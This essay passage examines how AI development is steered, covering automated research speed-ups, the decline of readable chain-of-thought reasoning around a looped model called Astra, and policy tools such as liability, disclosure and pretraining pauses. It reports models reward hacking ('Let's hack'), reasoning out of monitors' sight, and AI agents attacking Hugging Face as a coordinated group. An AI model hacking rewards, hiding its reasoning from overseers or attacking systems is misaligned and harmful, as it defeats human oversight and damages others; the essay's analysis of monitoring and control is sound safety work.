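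That is a strong result for automated search, but it is not quite the comparison Olah had in mind. Eight hours is a short time to develop a training method, and years of general experience with models are different from an explanation of how a particular model works. The experiment also used failures that public benchmarks can measure. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for safety, because an automated researcher's mistakes might go unnoticed on tasks that are harder to judge.

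Automated research is already speeding up development at Anthropic. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked inside the company for 11 weeks and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

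These figures don't show whether the gains came from better understanding or from trying more variants faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

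A faster pace leaves less time for interpretability to catch up. If capabilities advance twice as fast as before, the first five years of Amodei's forecast would bring ten years of progress at the old rate. Interpretability might speed up too, since AI systems can label features and run experiments. McGrath argues that using interpretability to control training gives researchers a clear measure of success, namely whether the model learned what they intended. An automated researcher could optimize for that measure, so automated search might itself produce better tools for deliberate design.

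Automation could also strengthen or weaken the field's attachment to its current techniques. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) compares science to a training algorithm that always steps downhill and may settle in a valley even when a deeper one lies beyond the next ridge. Mabrok warns that AI could become the most powerful cause of lock-in yet if scientists use it mainly to get more out of existing theories, which would make those theories harder to abandon.

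Mabrok also gives reasons for hope. AI systems have no careers or years of specialised training to protect, and they have read about ideas that people abandoned. In one of Mabrok's examples, the engineer Haithem Taha used a neglected 19th-century principle of mechanics to develop a new theory of how wings produce lift. An AI system could search for such matches between old ideas and current problems much more widely than any person could. Mabrok asserts that most scientific uses of AI reinforce existing approaches, but gives no count. The paper's case studies also come from other sciences, not from AI research.

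Arthur's second example shows how AI could either widen an established technique's lead or help an untried one overtake it. After 100 people have adopted technique A, a newcomer gets 20 from it and only 4 from the untried technique B. If AI makes A 50% more useful and does nothing for B, the gap grows from 16 to 26. If AI systems instead write B's missing software and tune it until it is as useful as if 60 people had already adopted it, newcomers would get 22 from B and choose it without a subsidy. Cheap trials would also help with Cowan's problem, since a laboratory could afford to keep testing a promising technique after a few early failures.

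The outcome therefore depends partly on what developers ask automated researchers to do. Chen and colleagues asked their system to improve an existing model by further training, so it had no opportunity to propose a different architecture. A similar experiment could address Olah's question more directly. Half of the automated researchers would get tools for inspecting the model, and the other half would get the same amount of computation for extra attempts. Auditors could then compare the resulting models on failures that neither group had known to look for.

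## Readable reasoning in deployed models, 2025 to 2026

Since 2024, developers have been able to learn a good deal about what their models are doing by reading the chain of thought, with hardly any interpretability work. This safeguard was a side effect of a technique that companies adopted because it raised scores. Its history since then is the clearest recent test of whether a useful property survives as developers keep changing their models to improve them.

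### Why models write out their reasoning

In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of school arithmetic problems. The accuracy of one OpenAI model rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

Writing helps because of the way a Transformer is laid out. Each layer passes its results up to the next, and later tokens can draw on work done for earlier ones, but no result travels from a high layer back down to a low one. The only way back is for the model to write a token, which then enters at the bottom like any other text. If each of *L* layers performs one step that depends on the step before, an immediate answer can rest on a chain of at most *L* steps. After the model has written *T* tokens, the longest possible chain is about

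$$L \times T$$

A model with 100 layers could take up to 100 successive steps of computation if it answered immediately, and up to about 100,000 if it wrote 1,000 tokens first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the written text to working memory.

This explains why models write out their reasoning, but not why people can read it. A model could in principle use tokens to mean something different from what they mean to people. Korbak and colleagues think models usually don't, because pretraining on human text makes them strongly tend to use words as people do.

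Companies then began training models to reason at length. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023. Reinforcement learning graded only the final answer, so it did not directly train models to keep bad intentions out of their chain of thought. Some models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring.

OpenAI noticed the value of readable reasoning early. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says it did this mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, and secondarily to prevent rivals from training on it. This was a modest case of steering without understanding, because OpenAI chose not to train away a useful by-product of a model whose internal workings it couldn't explain.

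### Early warnings and measurements

The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had about 40 authors, including Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They called monitorability a "fragile" opportunity and described several ways it could be lost. More reinforcement learning might pull the reasoning away from ordinary English, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the reasoning is clear. Developers might grade the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. Even grading only the answers could affect the reasoning, since the same parameters write both. And a new architecture might let a model reason at length without writing any of it down. One example they gave was a recurrent-depth model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues built that year.

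Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. But they didn't want companies to preserve monitorability in every case, because a small loss might be worth accepting for a large improvement in alignment, and a rigid commitment could rule out better safety methods.

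The first measurements were encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning could reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and answers. The research paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one while being easier to monitor. This took more computation, but an amount companies could manage. In February 2026, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* described monitorability as a by-product of reinforcement learning.

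In March 2026 OpenAI tested whether models could control their written reasoning when asked to. If they could, the text would be less trustworthy as evidence. The researchers added an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, to each of more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* gives the example of a genetics problem that a model had to work through without writing the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this only 5% of the time. Across 13 models, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to do so.

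Larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought. Longer reasoning reduced it, and so did reinforcement learning, which cut one small open model's score by more than 90%. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called this weak control "a feature, not a bug". But the researchers were relying on a favourable result of trial and error, and they admitted that they didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low as models improved.

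Adopting a rule was also not enough to protect the reasoning. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. For example, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that a model that rarely mentions a bad goal in its reasoning could learn to stop mentioning it without any change in its average monitorability score.

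### How recurrent depth works

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model used recurrent depth. The technique improved performance but meant that the model would reveal less of its thinking.

In an ordinary Transformer, each token passes through every layer once. A typical model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, works as follows:

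1. The first layers turn the text into internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers.
2. A block of middle layers processes those numbers.
3. The block's output goes back into the same block, which processes it again with the same parameters. This may happen many times.
4. The last layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token, and the model writes one.

If there are *a* layers before the block, *b* in it and *c* after it, *r* passes through the block give an effective depth of

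$$D = a + rb + c$$

Huginn, built by Geiping and colleagues, has eight layers and repeats the middle four. With 32 passes its effective depth is 2 + 32 × 4 + 2, or 132 layers, and with 64 passes it is 260. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives a milder example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44.

Looping lets a company get better performance from the same number of parameters. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post, cites a result in which running a block twice was worth about 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. Kahn (2026) notes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that this efficiency is valuable when many businesses are complaining about the cost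 of the best models.

The Universal Transformer, an earlier looped model, performed worse than the standard Transformer in the 2021 comparison of Transformer modifications. The return of looping in a frontier model is evidence against strong lock-in, since the field had not abandoned the idea for good. It also means that a weak lock-in to ordinary Transformers could no longer preserve the readability that came with them.

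The work done inside the loop never appears as text. Researchers call reasoning that happens entirely in a model's internal activity "neuralese." A looped Transformer's reasoning is only partly internal, because the model has to write a token before it can start another full round of calculation. The LessWrong post contrasts this design with a classic recurrent network, which could carry a growing internal memory through a whole task. Looping lengthens the unwritten chain of calculation behind each token, but the number of passes limits how long it can get.

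### The dispute over Astra

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that chains of thought had been among the few means of reconstructing an incident in July, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If those models had done most of their reasoning without writing it down, the investigators would have had much less evidence.

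Several of the experts Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write out its work on hard problems. Some outsiders added that a 32-layer model looped to run twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and that nobody had objected to companies adding layers. Raschka also questioned whether looping had much to do with hidden reasoning.

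Greenblatt was not fully reassured, because a company might be able to raise the number of passes in an existing looped model with little or no further training. Huginn, for example, rarely used 64 passes in training but could make use of them afterwards. Adding layers to an ordinary model means training a new one, which is slow and expensive.

It isn't clear that making more passes would be worthwhile. The LessWrong post includes a literature survey by Anthropic's model Fable, in which larger looped models tend to use fewer passes. Huginn averaged 32 at 3.5 billion parameters, a later model called Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion, used two. Another team's small models got worse somewhere between three and six passes and failed at nine, although a stabilised version could train with 12. The post's author guessed from Pachocki's figure that Astra makes three or four. If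 more passes bring little benefit, competition won't push companies towards hundreds of them. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the same pattern holds at their scale.

Researchers also disagree about how many successive operations are too many for a model to perform without writing text. Fabien Roger once proposed counting a model as relying on text if it never performed more than 100,000 in a row without writing. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could make 250 passes without writing and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving objected that such a limit is reassuring only if it is very low.

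Even a factor of two could matter. In experiments with open models, the length of problem that a model could solve without writing doubled when the number of layers rose by a factor of only 1.3. If that relation held, twice the depth would multiply the length by

$$2^{\ln 2/\ln 1.3} \approx 6.2$$

This estimate is probably too high for Astra. The experiments had several confounding factors, repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 instead of the model just before it. But the estimate shows why his answer didn't settle how much looping had contributed.

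OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The model's system card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* noted, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observed that models might be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. The system card also gave new results for the kind of test OpenAI had published in March. When Astra's chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, the model followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

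OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Part of its evidence about Astra's alignment came from reading the chain of thought, so the loss of monitorability makes that judgement somewhat less certain. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, blamed the loss on greater intelligence and not on the architecture. He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring had "no good substitute now". OpenAI promised not to accept further losses beyond a limit, but didn't say where the limit was.

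OpenAI had thus followed two of the 2025 recommendations, by measuring monitorability and publishing a bad result. It is harder to tell how much the result influenced the decision to release. The company says it limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, which suggests that safety affected the design.

### Whether written reasoning was ever a lasting safeguard

Some people had never expected written reasoning to stay readable for long. In May 2026, four months before the dispute, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. It drew on interviews with 25 experts and predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode without effective intervention.

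Pachocki's essay gives three reasons for the decline, none of which requires recurrent depth. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to grade many of those messages, so the ungraded reasoning is less clearly separated from graded text. Models have also become better at reasoning about and shaping their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining has made them much smarter before they write anything.

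A commenter on the LessWrong post predicted that AI systems that kept learning while they worked could develop their own concepts and even languages. Their chains of thought might then mean nothing to a human reader, even though they consisted of ordinary tokens. The prediction is speculative because today's models don't do this on any such scale, but it would apply to both looped and ordinary models.

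Readable reasoning can be a valuable safeguard even if it is temporary. Chains of thought helped people investigate the incident at Hugging Face, and a few more years of readable reasoning would give researchers time to improve interpretability. The argument that readability was bound to fade supports developing substitutes, but not giving it up sooner than necessary.

### What makes reasoning less readable

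Two months after Astra's release, OpenAI published a study of the causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, and their ability to control the chain of thought when they write one. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

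Models solved more without writing if they had lower perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity comes from the average loss *ℓ*, measured in natural logarithms:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\ell}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity might go with better unwritten reasoning because much human writing gives conclusions without the working. For example, a model can reliably predict "408" after "17 × 24 =" in a textbook only if it can do the multiplication internally. Pretraining therefore directly rewards unwritten reasoning, whether or not the developers intend it.

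Some architecture changes also improved unwritten reasoning. This supports part of the alarm over recurrent depth, but it doesn't show how much the technique contributed in Astra.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data, meanwhile, could increase control over written reasoning. This partly reversed the trend from March, when more reinforcement learning had gone with less control. Korbak reported that control had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Predictions based on the March trend would have been wrong within six months. Critics of trial and error describe this weakness, in which developers measure a property carefully but can't tell when it will change because they don't know what causes it.

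Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post of 5 December (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with stronger unwritten reasoning. In it, draganover asks every frontier laboratory to publish this relation for its own models, as OpenAI has done. The relation also matters for a proposal to cap perplexity, which might slow the growth of unwritten reasoning as a side effect.

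*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) estimates that Astra can solve, without written work, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the figure was about 6 minutes. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

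The nearly sevenfold increase is uncertain. When AISI first tested Astra, it warned that the model might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its score. Human minutes are also a rough measure of difficulty for a model. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on calculations that a model does in one pass, so the figure doesn't mean that Astra could plan a 40-minute project without writing out its reasoning.

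### Competition or capability

On one reading, competition led companies to choose less readable reasoning. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had signed a 2025 paper that named recurrent depth as a threat to monitorability. About a year later, when customers wanted cheaper models, OpenAI released a model that reportedly used it. The alternative was a smaller model that reasoned for longer, which could be easier to monitor but would be slower and more expensive. A company that chose this alone would have had higher costs than its rivals, while much of the benefit went to the public.

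The other interpretation is that models' reasoning becomes less readable as they become more capable, whichever path a company takes, much as people who get good at arithmetic stop writing down the easy steps. Even ordinary Transformers get better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity falls, and lowering perplexity has been a main aim of pretraining from the start. Anthropic has seen a similar trend in Mythos 5.2.

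The evidence so far suggests that capability is the larger cause. OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the decline to it, and found effects from pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as from architecture. They have an interest in this conclusion, because it makes the loss of readability look less like a choice. But it is also unwelcome to them, because if looping were the main cause, OpenAI could restore readability by removing it.

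A controlled experiment would help separate the two. A laboratory could train a looped model and an ordinary one to the same perplexity, give both the same later training, and compare how much reasoning each can do without writing it out. Publishing the figures that draganover asks for would be an easier first step. If one model could do much more unwritten reasoning than expected from its perplexity, the cause would probably be something else in its design or training.

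Readability does not necessarily fall on every path, because capability has more than one source. When companies first trained models to reason at length, the models scored higher by writing more, and monitorability improved along with performance. In the earlier drift formula, the correlation *ρ* between the two was positive. It seems to have turned negative as more of the gains came from what models can do before they write. Companies can influence the balance between these sources by how they divide computation between a larger model and longer reasoning. Competition makes them favour whichever gives more performance for the money, so it may explain why nobody has offset the decline in readability, even if it didn't cause most of it.

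Developers had already built monitors and methods of investigation around readable text, but those investments did not stop the move towards unwritten reasoning. A little more lock-in might have helped. Lock-in could later favour unwritten reasoning instead. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher, warned that if large groups of AI agents began communicating in neuralese, returning to ordinary language would be very expensive for the companies that used them. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that gains in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability. A rule to that effect would be much cheaper to follow before such a change than after it.

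Developers may also be able to train readability back in. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, and their co-authors tested an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. Their measure is mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces an observer's uncertainty:

$$I = H(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - H(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt and reasoning})$$

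*H* is uncertainty in bits. Suppose someone who has seen only a request thinks a model is equally likely to comply or refuse, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading the model's reasoning makes them 90% sure which it will do, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.53 bits of information.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because of training that compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the extra training made unsafe answers easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it doesn't directly reward a model for satisfying one. But it puts pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has tried to avoid since o1-preview.

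This is a promising case of steering because the researchers improved a safety property without having to explain the model's internal workings. The training addresses reasoning that is badly written or uninformative, but a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still have little need to write it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open how well the gains would survive further training, particularly as models become able to do more without a chain of thought. A frontier company would have to test that on its own models, and then keep funding the extra training stage even if it did not improve their scores.

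## Attempts to change the direction or pace of AI development

Companies have little reason to keep paying for a safeguard that does not raise their models' scores. Researchers, funders and governments have tried to give them a reason by rewarding different research, paying for alternatives, making companies pay for harm and writing rules. In autumn 2026, the heads of leading AI companies also began asking for limits on how fast their own companies may develop AI.

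### What earns researchers credit

Chris Olah and Shan Carter launched the online journal *Distill* in March 2017. They argued that a field that explains its ideas badly builds up "research debt", because every newcomer has to struggle through the same material. *Distill* published articles as web pages with interactive diagrams. It was peer-reviewed, so a clear explanation could count as a publication when its author applied for academic jobs, and it offered a $10,000 prize for outstanding explanations.

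*Distill* published some of the founding work of interpretability, including a series from 2020 on the circuits inside the image classifier InceptionV1. In July 2021 its editors announced a one-year break, which they said might last indefinitely. The volunteers who ran the journal were burning out, and they doubted that authors who could publish on their own sites needed a journal. Olah's team at Anthropic soon began publishing on its own site, in much the same format.

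Interpretability has since become an established field with teams at several large companies, but it's hard to say how much *Distill* contributed. Companies also hire interpretability researchers for practical reasons, such as working out why a model misbehaved. Olah had hoped that many more researchers would move from building models to studying them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a different way of spreading norms, through recruitment. Dario Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in it. He calls this a race to the top. It works best for a company in the lead, and Amodei admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

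In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the hiring tactic but objects to the strategy because it draws Anthropic's rivals into two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes, the benefit of the first race does not make up for the harm from the second. Amodei offers anecdotes about the first race but no way to compare its benefits with that harm.

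### Paying for alternatives

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He doubted that governments could fully enforce a ban on any technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Opposition to nuclear power delayed some reactor designs, and perhaps stopped them, mainly by making them expensive to develop.

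Nielsen's larger criticism is that people often can't agree which technologies are protective. A missile shield, which sounds defensive, could make a country more willing to attack first because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Some well-informed people say that brain-computer interfaces obviously reduce the risks from AI by making humans more capable, while others say the interfaces would obviously give companies and governments power over people's minds. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom himself recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, but few people worried about AI would now call that protective.

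Interpretability has the same problem, since the tools that reveal a model's faults might also help developers build more capable models. Nielsen recommends regularly re-evaluating each line of work and getting independent opinions. That is sensible, but a funder who must keep checking whether a project reduces risk gets little help from the label.

Two programmes try to develop safer kinds of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit organisation LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million. Its planned "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by blocking proposed actions when it estimated that the probability of harm was too high. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The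 programme's original design has three parts: a mathematical model of the world in which an AI will act, a precise statement of what must not happen in that world, and a checker that accepts the AI's plans only if they come with a proof that they meet this requirement.

LawZero's and ARIA's programmes are both examples of deliberate design, and both are tiny by the industry's standards. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), about 2,700 times LawZero's starting budget. ARIA's approach also depends on an accurate description of the relevant part of the world, which may be possible for an electricity grid but is much harder for an assistant that deals with people.

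The main objection to such programmes is that a safer paradigm rarely becomes competitive enough for anyone to adopt it. Customers want AI agents that complete tasks, so a system built without goals starts at a disadvantage. On this view, people would do better to add safeguards to the technology already in use, or to regulate it, as they did with high-pressure boilers.

Supporters reply that an alternative can be useful before it is competitive. A company that finds strong evidence that its models are deceiving it will be tempted to explain the evidence away if its only other option is to shut down its main product for years. It would have much less reason to do so if it could switch within months to a system that was nearly as good. A half-finished research programme might help too, because people could later ask AI systems to complete it. But a purely theoretical alternative would not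 make an immediate switch easier, so LawZero and ARIA would have to get well beyond theory for this argument to hold.

Both sides have some historical support. Governments got refrigerator makers to stop using ozone-destroying gases and oil companies to remove lead from petrol, although the substitutes initially cost more. In both cases the harm was well established, and consumers hardly had to change anything because the replacement did the same job.

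Solar power is a more disputed example. Germany and other countries paid generous guaranteed prices for solar electricity when it was far too expensive to compete. Over the long run, the price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth with each doubling of total production. At that rate, the fraction of the original price that remains after *k* doublings is

$$0.8^{k}$$

so five doublings cut the price by about two thirds. This is how Arthur's early subsidy is supposed to work. Sceptics reply that panels might have become cheap anyway, though more slowly, through general progress in manufacturing. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a smaller share of its total energy, so it has not yet replaced fossil fuels either.

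### Prices and liability

The car industry provides better evidence that incentives can redirect research. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied patents from over 3,000 companies and inventors, counting those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for ordinary combustion engines as dirty.

The researchers calculated a fuel price for each car company based on the countries where it sells, to separate the effect of fuel prices from other changes over the same decades. A company that depends on a country with rising fuel taxes faces a larger price change than one that sells mostly elsewhere. Companies facing a 10% higher price produced about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones.

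The researchers also found path dependence. Companies that had patented more clean technology went on to patent more of it, and companies also followed the kind of research that inventors around them were doing. This hinders a shift to clean technology at first, because most experience is with combustion engines, but helps it once clean research has built up. In the researchers' simulations, fuel prices 40% above their 2005 level would have let the stock of clean inventions overtake the stock of dirty ones in about 15 years.

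Technological development can be both path dependent and steerable, and a strong enough incentive can make path dependence help the steering. But patents measure research, not which cars people drive. Fuel prices also give drivers a direct reason to want efficient cars, whereas an AI model doesn't cost its users more when its reasoning is hard to follow. A government would first have to impose a cost on opacity or on the harm it causes.

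*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares ways to steer research, using a theoretical model inspired by the debate over AI. In the model, scientists divide their effort between two architectures. Either might prove harmful, and people find out mainly by using them.

Left alone, too many of Gans's scientists work on whichever architecture is ahead. A simplified example, which ignores harm, illustrates why. Suppose ten teams each have a 30% chance of finding the next improvement to the architecture they work on. The improvement is worth 2 on the leading architecture and 1 on the other, however many teams find it, and all the teams working on an architecture split the reward. If *n* teams choose the leader, the expected total value is

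$$2\,(1-0.7^{\,n}) + (1-0.7^{\,10-n})$$

The total is highest, at about 2.52, when six teams work on the leading architecture. But a team on the other architecture can then earn more by switching, and teams keep switching until eight work on the leader, which lowers the total to about 2.39. The last teams to switch mostly take a share of a reward that the teams already there would probably have earned anyway, and they leave the other architecture with less chance of improving.

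Gans finds that whether a government should support the neglected architecture as insurance depends on the size of the harm. Suppose each advance adds 10 to an architecture's benefits, and the architecture turns out to do harm worth 15. After one advance it is not worth using, but after two its benefits exceed the harm by 5. Extra research on the leading architecture can therefore also be insurance, because it may raise the benefits enough to outweigh the harm. This assumes that the harm stays the same as the technology improves. If more capable AI can do more damage, as most people who worry about it believe, such research is much less useful as insurance.

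Gans also ranks four policies for dealing with an architecture that people have found to be harmful:

- A ban on research does worst, since people can go on using the existing harmful version.
- A ban on use is better, but it also rules out a later version whose benefits might exceed its harm.
- A tax equal to the known harm leaves that possibility open.
- Liability for actual damage does at least as well as the tax, because it also makes people consider harm that nobody has discovered yet.

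The order can change when the harm is very large. If an architecture's harm would exceed its benefits even after two advances, the case for banning it becomes much stronger. Liability also works less well if a company can cause more damage than it can pay for, and a disaster caused by AI could bankrupt any company. Gans's results therefore favour liability for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, but give little support for relying on it to prevent catastrophes. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei likewise wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation.

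### Disclosure and scrutability

In 2025, Amodei proposed a race to understand models but wanted only light regulation. He argued that interpretability was so young a science that it wasn't clear what tests a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before releasing a model, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which were more careful. That year, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

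Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on the share of the company's research that AI systems do, how well people can oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders would need such figures to check any promise to slow down.

Voluntary disclosure is limited because the most informative facts are often the ones a company least wants its rivals to have. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about Anthropic's rate of progress for this reason. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore know how much they can't check, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. A government inspector could see such evidence without publishing it. Amodei wants all frontier companies to give outside evaluators roughly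 the access that employees have, and notes that banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.

O'Keefe and Winter's principle is that capability must not come at the expense of scrutability. It would change what companies build as well as what they reveal. A law based on it might require companies to show that each new model is at least as easy to examine as the last. That would give developers a direct reason to prefer more readable techniques and to invest in new ways of examining models before giving up old ones.

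Such a law would be hard to write. Models solve more problems without written reasoning as their perplexity falls, so a strict requirement to preserve readable reasoning could forbid ordinary improvements in pretraining. If the law let companies replace readable reasoning with another safeguard, such as probes, regulators would have to decide whether the replacement was as good, and nobody has a reliable way to do that yet. In practice, the requirement might therefore limit capability until someone found a way to compare the safeguards.

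### Slowing down

In 2025, Amodei suggested using part of a US lead over China in AI to work on interpretability. He expected export controls on chips to provide that lead. If the two countries reached powerful AI at the same time, he wrote, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow AI development, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together as a fanatical group. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

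He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act by themselves, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He argued that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it provided even "an extra year or two" for alignment research before models became critically capable.

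Amodei doesn't offer a forecast to support this claim about how fast alignment research will progress. Recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic's automated researchers quickly found fixes for ten known kinds of alignment failure, but interpretability has moved more slowly than its supporters hoped, and two leading teams have lowered their ambitions.

Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that this is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to the same passage, they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, they don't have the lead of one or two years that Amodei had hoped to use. In the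 comments, RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Anthropic's six-week delay in starting pretraining may do little to postpone dangerous AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports a model of its effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The model's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company should have a better training recipe and better tools when pretraining starts than it would have had in November.

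Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay has a real commercial cost and gives Anthropic's safety and security teams more time to prepare for this model, but it barely changes the process that produces better models.

A waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Researchers could keep working during the wait, but with older models. Anthropic promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and to let an agency extend it.

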